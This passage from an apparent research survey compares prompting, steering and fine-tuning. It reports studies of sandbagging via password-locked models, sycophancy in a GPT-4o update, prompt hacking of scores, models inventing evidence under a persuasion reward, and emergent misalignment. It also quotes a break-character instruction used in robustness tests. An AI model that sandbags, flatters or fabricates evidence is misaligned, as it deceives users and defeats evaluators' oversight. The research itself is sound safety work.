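| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | **2.2 times** | **5.26** | **31%** |

TextGrad's prompts were also more repetitive. The share of repeated three-word sequences rose by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for PrefPO and 1.2 for PrefPO-Minimal. Sixteen of the researchers' colleagues graded prompts for ten of the requests and also preferred PrefPO's, by 3.53 to 2.60, although they agreed little with one another.

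"Prompt hacking" here means adding restrictions beyond those in the task to make the output more likely to pass. When the task asked for at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. This is milder than the preamble in the contract case, because the output still meets the user's stated requirements. Aiming for 280 words when the limit is 300 may even be sensible. But the added restrictions rule out many acceptable answers, and Singhal and colleagues argue that this lowers quality in ways the score doesn't measure.

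The hacking rates are rough estimates. A language model did all the flagging, with no human check, and it flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one for the line "Make sure the response is in English." Longer prompts also contain more lines it could flag, which may explain some of TextGrad's high rate.

PrefPO still depends on its judge. On the requests with exact constraints, the judge picked the better prompt, or one of two equally good ones, 82.3% of the time. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it did so 90.0% of the time when given 50 examples with the correct answers, but only about half the time when given no answers. Without the answers, the prompt writer's revisions lowered accuracy on average.

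## Behaviour that prompts fail to reach, and training that uses both

A prompt search can fail even when its judge scores outputs accurately. There may be no prompt that produces the behaviour, the search may have missed one that does, or the model may lack the skill. A developer can't tell these causes apart from the score, which stops rising in each case. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by building models whose hidden abilities they already know.

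### Capabilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt doesn't count as reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as one containing a French–English dictionary would in a translation test.

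The researchers were concerned that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in a safety test, and that developers who only prompted it could miss a dangerous ability. To study this, they fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Their coding model, with seven billion weights, wrote good programs with the password and imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B without it.

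They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password:

- **Good demonstrations.** On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred.
- **Weaker demonstrations.** Training on answers from Llama 7B made the locked models better than Llama 7B, but often left them far below their performance with the password.
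- **Rewards alone.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability to write code and to explain mistakes in it. It did worse on maths, where a model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few right answers to reward.

One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Training on one subject usually unlocked the model's abilities in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

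These models clearly have a working prompt, but a search could easily miss it. If the password is an arbitrary string, a near miss earns no extra reward, so a method such as OPRO couldn't tell when it was getting closer. Some other prompt might still unlock the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing prompting, because they didn't try to make the models resist jailbreaks. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability, but they don't show that prompting can't.

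Other hidden abilities may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given it by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training.

### Unlocking a model from the inside

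*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden capabilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover these capabilities, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code. The 2026 paper then tested a different kind of steering.

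Instead of adding a vector to the activations, their method, reference-grafting, finds the direction $v$ in which honest and sandbagging activations differ, and sets the activation $h$ to its honest value $t^*$ along that direction:

$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. A threshold like this would explain why adding a modest vector often fails.

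On multiple-choice questions, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third. A direction fitted on school science questions unlocked hazardous knowledge hidden in a model. Grafting worked on three specialised coding models but was fragile on a general one. It failed on circuit-broken models, whose training disrupts the relevant activations again in later layers.

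Grafting needs examples of honest behaviour, and Le and colleagues got these for the password-locked models by running them with the password. They therefore already had a prompt that worked, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning didn't need one. Le and colleagues' result is better evidence of where in the model an ability is suppressed than of how to discover an unknown ability.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied models that underperformed because a prompt gave them an incentive to. They switched off a small share of the attention heads, the components that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. They chose heads whose activity had become less coordinated with that of related heads. In all 16 combinations of model and selection method,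 this recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads did on average. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

### What a prompt can change in attention

Researchers can also use the mathematics of attention to study what a prompt can do. At each position, an attention head assigns weights that add up to one across all the positions it can read, then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examined how this average changes when a prompt or prefix comes before the content.

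They studied prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors before the content at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so the limits of prefixes also apply to prompts. Suppose that position $i$ originally gives weight $A_{ij}$ to content position $j$, and that a prefix of one vector $s$ takes a share $\alpha_i$ of its attention. The new weights and the new output are

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i,$$

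where $t_i$ is the original output and $W_V$ is a fixed matrix. If three words had weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prefix takes half the attention, they now have 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still counts twice as much as the second. The prefix can shrink the original output and add a vector in a fixed direction, but it can't make the head prefer the second word. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that determine the weights.

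The result is exact for one layer whose content inputs stay the same, which in a real model means the first. The added vector changes what the next layer receives, and so can change attention there, though in more restricted ways than fine-tuning. Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers:

| Tasks learned in pretraining | Target task | Prefix-tuning | Training weights |
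|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% | **85%** |
| Sort up, sort down, add one, add two | One of the same four | 90–98% | high |
| The same four | Sort up, then add one | 93% | not reported |
| The same four | Count how often each number occurs | 0–1% | **92%** |

The prefixes could select a skill or combine two, but they couldn't create the counting skill. A LoRA update with the same number of trainable values did create it, so the prefixes' size doesn't explain their failure.

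Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large language models, which have many more skills to combine than the toy models they tested. The toy models also wrote only the answer, so the experiments didn't test prompts that make a model write out intermediate steps. Those steps give later positions new text to attend to.

### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Several proofs seem to contradict this. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. But the proof relies on weights chosen for this purpose, whereas a developer has to work with an existing model. Petrov and colleagues use the same distinction to reconcile their result with their own later proof. With some weights, a transformer that has a prefix is universal because it never needs to change its attention.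 According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for this kind of result if the number of layers grows with the length of the text.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a single attention layer with random rather than specially chosen weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones, given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt makes the layer imitate a classical statistical method that estimates a function by averaging known values near the query. The prompt therefore contains the function, as it contained the dictionary in the translation test, and it consists of vectors that need not correspond to any words.

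Soft prompts also have limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit in a one-layer transformer. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains such limits by treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. This evidence can make one familiar task more probable than another, but it can't make a task probable if pretraining gave that task no probability.

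Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a working prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete when the prompt must be ordinary text. A developer can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that useful prompts are usually hard to find.

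They also show that a prompt much shorter than the required answer has little effect on the later part of that answer. One that is far too long can outweigh the question, so that the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions. The proof doesn't give a practical threshold. GEPA's page-long prompts still produced search queries specific to each question, so the problem evidently doesn't arise at that length.

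Another result by Yu and colleagues limits how much a prompt's success rate on $N$ examples can differ from its success rate on new ones. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, a prompt of at most $L$ tokens and probability $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8L\ln(T+1)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, guaranteeing a difference of no more than ten points with 95% confidence would take about 890,000 examples. Real searches use a few hundred at most. The bound requires so many because it covers every possible 100-token string, including ones that memorise the examples, while a prompt writer tests only a few dozen sensible instructions.

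### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a working prompt | A password-locked model | Another method finds a prompt that works |
| The skill is there, but no text brings it out | Hard to establish | A few demonstrations or a small activation edit restore the skill, while varied searches keep failing |
| The model lacks the skill | Counting, in the toy transformers | Fine-tuning needs many examples and improves gradually |

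The second explanation is hard to prove, because some untried prompt might still work. Successful fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either, since it can teach a new skill or reveal one the model already had. The number of examples it needs is a better clue to which of these happened.

In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, GEPA earned more reward after it saw a trained model's answers, so better prompts existed that its earlier search had missed. Reinforcement learning's lead over GEPA in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments is harder to interpret, because the long training run could have taught the model something new. Prompt search does best on tasks where the model already has the skill but doesn't use it.

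### Training a prompt into the weights

If a prompt brings out a useful skill, a developer can train the model to show it without the prompt. This is called prompt distillation, or context distillation. The model answers questions with the prompt $p$, and training makes the same answers more probable without it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

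The developer no longer pays for the prompt's tokens on every call, and the model can go on improving from there.

BetterTogether, by Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, includes a simple form of this. It first searches for worked examples to put in the prompt. It then runs the system on training questions, keeps the runs that end in a correct answer, replaces the optimised prompt with a plain one and fine-tunes the model on the result. Finally, it searches for worked examples again. These are the results on HotpotQA:

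| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 17.2% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Prompts only | 33.8% | 33.3% | **46.9%** |
| Weights only | 22.9% | 12.2% | 34.8% |
| Prompts, weights, then prompts | **37.6%** | **34.8%** | 46.7% |

Soylu and colleagues tested three tasks on three models, and a method combining prompt optimisation with weight training scored highest in seven of the nine cases. Its margin over prompt optimisation alone was often only about a point, and they tried three combinations, which gave the combined approach more chances to win. Training only the weights did badly, partly because the model learned from its own successful outputs and produced few of them with a plain prompt. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) instead follows the prompt search with a version of GRPO for systems with several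 modules.

### P2O uses prompts to make hard problems learnable

Joint Policy and Prompt Optimization (P2O), by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, uses prompts to get some successes on problems that the model almost always fails, which otherwise give GRPO little or nothing to learn from. One pass through the training data works as follows:

1. The model attempts each maths problem six times. A problem counts as hard if at most one attempt succeeds.
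2. GEPA searches for prompt templates that help with the hard problems.
3. On the next pass, the model attempts those problems with the templates, usually a mixture of them for each problem.
4. A variant of GRPO compares the answers and updates the weights as if the model had written them without a template.

For a hard problem $x$ with template $z$, the update uses

$$A(x,\tilde y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x), \qquad \tilde y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z,x),$$

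where $A$ is the advantage. The template $z$ helps to produce the answer $\tilde y$ but doesn't appear in the probability that training changes. A filter skips tokens whose probability differs too much with and without the template. As the model improves, GEPA moves on to the problems that are still hard.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, none of which used templates. In these runs, the model as it was before training wrote the templates.

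| Model | Training problems | GRPO, six attempts | GRPO, eight attempts | P2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 from DeepMath | 54.8% | 54.9% | **63.0%** |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 from DeepScaler | 60.5% | 56.4% | **64.7%** |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000 from DeepMath | 59.2% | not run | **64.0%** |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000 from DeepScaler | 61.7% | not run | **65.6%** |

GRPO with eight attempts uses as many rollouts as P2O, counting P2O's prompt search. On DeepScaler, it scored four points lower than GRPO with six attempts, which suggests that training runs vary by several points. A single four-point gain for P2O would therefore be weak evidence. But P2O also scored higher with 10,000 training problems from each source, by 6.1 and 5.3 points, so the overall improvement is probably real.

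The most informative ablation left the template in the text when calculating the update. Average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below the 60.5% of ordinary GRPO, because the model had learned to solve hard problems with templates that the test didn't provide. Replacing GEPA with one round of reflection on each hard problem also did worse than GRPO, at 50.4% on DeepMath. The filter helped the larger model by two to three points but made almost no difference on average to the smaller one.

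The main comparison doesn't include the original model using GEPA's prompts without further training, so it doesn't show how much the prompts could have achieved alone. The best prompt for a test may also not be the best for training. When the stronger model Kimi-K2 wrote the templates, they scored higher during the search but led to weaker trained models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from reasoning close to its own.

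### E-SPL keeps the prompt

Evolutionary System Prompt Learning (E-SPL) also changes prompts and weights together, but the finished model still uses its system prompt. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, start with one system prompt and build up a population of prompts. In each training step, the model attempts the same problems several times with each of several prompts, and the software uses the results to update both the weights and the prompts.

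The software updates the weights by comparing each reward with the average for the same problem and prompt, so an answer gets credit for beating others written with that prompt, not for having had a better prompt. To update the prompts, it ranks them and adjusts their ratings using TrueSkill, a system developed for ranking players. Ratings are useful because the weights keep changing, so scores from different steps aren't comparable. A frozen copy of the original model then uses the attempts made with the best prompt to edit that prompt, and sometimes also combines the strengths of several prompts.

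| Test | Model | Reinforcement learning alone | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | **60.6%** |
| HMMT, November 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0% | **52.7%** |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.8% | **45.1%** |
| Answering questions with a search engine | gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | **48.6%** |

E-SPL also beat the same prompt search with frozen weights. The gap was widest on the search task, where prompt search alone reached 34.0%. On the maths tests, E-SPL scored 6% to 13% higher in relative terms than prompt search alone, which itself beat reinforcement learning alone on AIME and BeyondAIME. Prompt search improved quickly and then levelled off.

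Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. With equal computation, E-SPL's scores were 4.4% higher than GRPO's on HMMT and 15.1% higher on BeyondAIME, in relative terms. E-SPL also beat a version that finished the prompt search before starting reinforcement learning. However, the training sets were small, with 100 problems for the AIME test and 196 for the search task. All the weight training also used LoRA. A longer run with more data might favour reinforcement learning more.

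### What distillation hides

Zhang and colleagues found mistakes in E-SPL's prompts that a reader could correct without retraining the model. One was a rule for finding the largest number that always divides a product such as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$. The rule gives 12 instead of 24 because it doesn't account for one of the two even factors always being divisible by four.

P2O's templates are readable too, and a developer can keep them after training. They show what helped to produce the training answers, but not what the model learned from those answers. The model may have learned only part of a template's advice, or may apply it to problems it doesn't suit. Deleting a line from the template after distillation doesn't change the model's behaviour, so Biddulph and Carroll's method of removing an exploit from the prompt would have to be used before then.

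Keeping the prompt preserves only some of this legibility. E-SPL also changes the model's weights, and reinforcement learning can store an exploit in them that appears in none of its prompts. A developer could test for this by running the trained model with a plain prompt and the original model with the evolved one, then checking which shows the behaviour.

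## Whether prompted behaviour lasts as well as trained behaviour

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, and OpenAI used first a new prompt and then older weights to correct this. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

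People at OpenAI wrote the new prompt by hand, so the episode is evidence about system prompts in general, not about prompt optimisation. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

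The prompt was the faster remedy, but OpenAI treated it as a stopgap. The company said the prompt reduced much of the harm, though it published no measurements, and still rolled the model back. The rollback was also fairly quick because the earlier weights still existed. Retraining the model to remove the fault would probably have taken much longer.

The fault came from training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it had liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training and its system prompts.

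### Long conversations

A prompt can work well on the first reply and then lose its effect. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about school. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire scored out of 54.

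Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the software inserted reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting value. The student model saw each reminder only for its next reply. The percentages in the last column compare the rate of decline after turn eight, when reminders could first have an effect.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
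|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two general sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviours, when needed | 26.6 | **18.9** | **87%** |

The 87% figure excludes the early decline, which affected every group. Over the whole conversation, the group with specific corrections lost 7.7 points and the group without reminders lost 19.9, so the loss was 61% smaller with specific corrections. The scoring also favoured the specific corrections, because the model that wrote them saw the judges' ratings for each questionnaire item, and the same questionnaire then measured the result.

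The effect of a reminder was short-lived. With the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a repeat of the whole persona, and fell by 5.2 points over intervals that didn't.

One suspected cause is that the prompt receives a shrinking share of the model's attention. If attention were spread evenly over every token, a prompt of $n_p$ tokens in a conversation of $n_c$ further tokens would have the share

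$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}.$$

If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 500-token prompt would get half of it after 500 tokens of conversation and 2.4% after 20,000. Real attention is far from even, so these figures show only that the prompt's share falls as the conversation grows, not by how much. The model uses its trained weights to compute every token, however long the conversation is.

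As a prompt's effect weakens, the model returns to the behaviour it learned in training. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and tested them at ten points in conversations of more than 100 rounds. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model with a persona from the same model without one had fallen by 41%. The conversations fitted within the models' context limits, so the prompt was still in context. Personas faded faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked about the character. They also faded in larger models, but less.

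Models also follow simple instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, with instructions such as not to use any pronouns. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and by up to 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When models were given three instructions from the start, accuracy fell by 38% on average. When the user replaced an instruction, accuracy returned to its original level and then usually declined faster than before. The instructions came from the user's messages, so the results may not apply exactly to system prompts.

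The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its experiments, and at a lower level when reminders were given. Leins and colleagues found that scores were still falling at turn 28 of their conversations. They suggest that users with a task may keep bringing up the goal, whereas the friend in their experiment never mentioned the persona. For long prompts with many requirements, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction at the end often restores compliance to 90–100%.

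Training can make a persona last longer, although the training has to resemble the conversations the model will have. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for each reply that a judge considered consistent with its persona. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55% and worked better than supervised fine-tuning. The model still had the persona in its prompt, so it was learning to follow a prompt for longer. The evaluation used the same kind of judge as the reward, though the researchers had also checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

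Behaviour trained on single replies can drift much as prompted behaviour does. *DIAL* (2026) trained small add-on modules to make a model express a chosen concept more or less strongly. With modules trained on single replies, the overall score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn of a conversation. A version trained with earlier turns in its context stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

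Developers usually want the model to follow the system prompt if a user contradicts it. This order of priority is called an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that many attacks on language models are failures of this hierarchy. These include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model reads.

Models differ in whether they give system prompts priority over user instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting system and user instructions about formatting, wording or style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, even though its activations contained enough information to predict which instruction it would follow. In a test of four conflicts,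 steering those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier results in which telling a model that its system prompt takes priority did little to make it follow that prompt over conflicting instructions. Researchers have had to train models to resolve these conflicts, for example with reinforcement learning. How well a prompt holds up against conflicting instructions therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

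Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared prompted and trained personas directly. They gave three small open models 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malevolent one, by system prompt, activation steering or fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had two stages:

1. A larger model answered questions in character, following about ten written statements of the persona. The small model learned to prefer these answers to its own.
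2. The small model wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, then trained on the results.

The researchers then asked each model 500 questions, adding one of eight instructions to break character, such as one telling it to ignore role-play and respond as its real self. A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from the answer. Prompted models often went back to being the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up better than prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Personas trained in both stages were the most robust on average.

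This result is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems. If a model is playing a part because of its system prompt, it is somewhat reasonable for it to stop when a user asks for its real self. Training changed how the model behaves when it isn't playing a part, which is different from making it obey the system prompt over the user. But a user who dislikes a trained trait may be unable to switch it off.

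Fine-tuning was not always robust either. In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary style, and the fine-tuned model then responded to "Tell me more". After only the first stage of training, the fine-tuned models often returned to the ordinary style, with classifier scores of 0.66 to 0.84 out of 1. The second stage raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.95.

### A new model under the same prompt

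The GPT-4o episode also shows how a prompt's effect can depend on the model's version. Observers first blamed the prompt's line about matching the user's vibe. OpenAI later said the line was not the cause, and Willison notes reports that it had been in the prompt long before the update. If so, the line had accompanied a less sycophantic model, and new weights changed the behaviour while the instruction stayed the same.

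A prompt's effect can vary between models. GEPA's prompts kept most of their benefit on a second model, but other optimised prompts have helped one model and done nothing for another. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested one prompting method on three models, using scores from 0 to 4 that combine success at the target behaviour with relevance and fluency. When the target was an exact feature of wording, a prompt without examples scored 3.21 on Gemma 2 9B and 3.35 on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 2.10 on Llama 3.1 8B. With three examples, all three models scored between 3.15 and 3.22. Examples may make a prompt less sensitive to a change of model, although these were different model families, not successive versions of one.

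A new model version can also give the system prompt more or less priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that larger models in the Gemma 4 family gave more priority to system instructions than smaller ones did.

Developers generally have to repeat fine-tuning when they move to a new model, but they can reuse the training materials. Maiya and colleagues measured which of about 150 character traits each of their three models preferred to express. Before training, the models' rankings of these traits had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training each model separately on the same loving persona made their characters more similar, raising the average correlation to 0.87.

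### How specific a prompt can be

Xu and colleagues designed their benchmark, SteerEval, mainly to test control at different levels of detail. At the broadest level, the model might have to sound enthusiastic. At the middle level, it has to do so in a particular manner, such as with celebratory emphasis, and at the most specific level, it has to include a particular word, such as "hooray". The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets at each level in each area.

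These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three areas. DiffMean steers the model with the average difference between activations on matching and non-matching examples. RePS learns its steering vector through training.

| Method | Broad goal | Particular manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | **3.21** | **3.12** |
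| Steering with DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering with RePS | **3.02** | 2.72 | 1.92 |

In SteerEval, prompting stayed strong as the targets became more specific, while both forms of steering got worse. One would expect this if a steering vector can push a model towards enthusiasm but cannot reliably specify a single word. SteerEval doesn't test fine-tuning and uses only single-turn requests, so its good results for prompts don't show how long the behaviour lasts.

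Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with activation steering on 50 behaviours. They list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 to 69.4). It scored much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1) and stock characters such as pirates (67.1 to 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a general tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie.

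Steered answers also scored lower than prompted ones on average relevance to the question (44.0 against about 80) and on coherence (49.3 against about 88). This may be because the steering was applied at a fixed strength. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Steering modules they trained to imitate this pattern outperformed existing steering methods.

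### Further training with a conflicting reward

Developers often continue training a model after they have settled on its instructions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps following guidance in its prompt when the training reward favours ignoring it. The model plays a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It has three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict, and is supposed to use only the evidence provided.

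The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,121 cases. The reward was based on

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - \lambda\sum_k x_k,$$

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's estimates of the probability of conviction before and after the argument, and $x_k$ is 1 if a judge detects misaligned tactic $k$. The 11 such tactics include inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressuring the juror. In the basic experiment $\lambda$ was zero, so only persuasion counted.

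With a sceptical juror, training raised Qwen3-4B's average effect on the juror's estimate from 0.49 to 0.86. It also raised the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six.

The researchers then put definitions of all the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt. In some runs, they also fine-tuned the model beforehand on arguments that used no misaligned tactics. These are the reductions in the number of different misaligned tactics per case:

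| Method | Measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and clean examples from the same model | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and a penalty in the reward | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
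| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini examples and a penalty | After 200 steps | **72.1%** | **60.5%** |

Without the penalty, the improvements faded during reinforcement learning and the models quickly went back to misaligned tactics, even though the guidance stayed in the prompt throughout. In some cases, a model correctly identified a tactic as prohibited in its reasoning and then used it anyway.

The effect of the earlier fine-tuning also faded, so storing good behaviour in the weights didn't protect it from a reward that favoured something else. However, models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples still behaved better than untreated models at the same point in training.

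A hypothetical example shows why the penalty made a difference. Suppose an honest argument raises the juror's estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, and adding a false witness raises it to 0.7. Without a penalty, the honest argument earns 0.4 and the dishonest one 0.6, whatever the prompt contains. With the researchers' penalty of $\lambda = 0.3$, the dishonest argument earns 0.3, less than the honest one.

The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. Training with guidance and a penalty improved Qwen3-4B's effect on the juror by only 27%, compared with about 75% when it was trained for persuasion alone. The reduction in misaligned tactics may be somewhat overstated, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as juror, applied the penalty and measured the result. The prosecutor could have learned tactics that this model doesn't recognise.

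### Side effects of fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues also found that training the models only on trials made them invent more claims in other tasks, when selling a house or giving nutrition advice. Qwen3-8B's invented claims more than doubled.

Training on a narrower task can have even broader effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

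Narrow examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues put such examples in the prompts of three frontier models without changing their weights. With 64 examples, the models gave broadly misaligned answers to between 2% and 17% of unrelated questions. With 256 examples, the rate reached 58% in the worst case. An optimiser that adds worked examples to a prompt could therefore cause misbehaviour well beyond the task if those examples came from reward hacking.

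Even a short description of a character can affect a model's safety. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models were at first more likely to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones with personas than without them. They became better at refusing harmful requests as the persona faded, so drift can sometimes improve safety.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for each score. The same two personas raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by more than ten points. Despite the clear losses on TruthfulQA, Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training reduced general abilities only for the malevolent persona,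 whose written character encouraged misleading answers.

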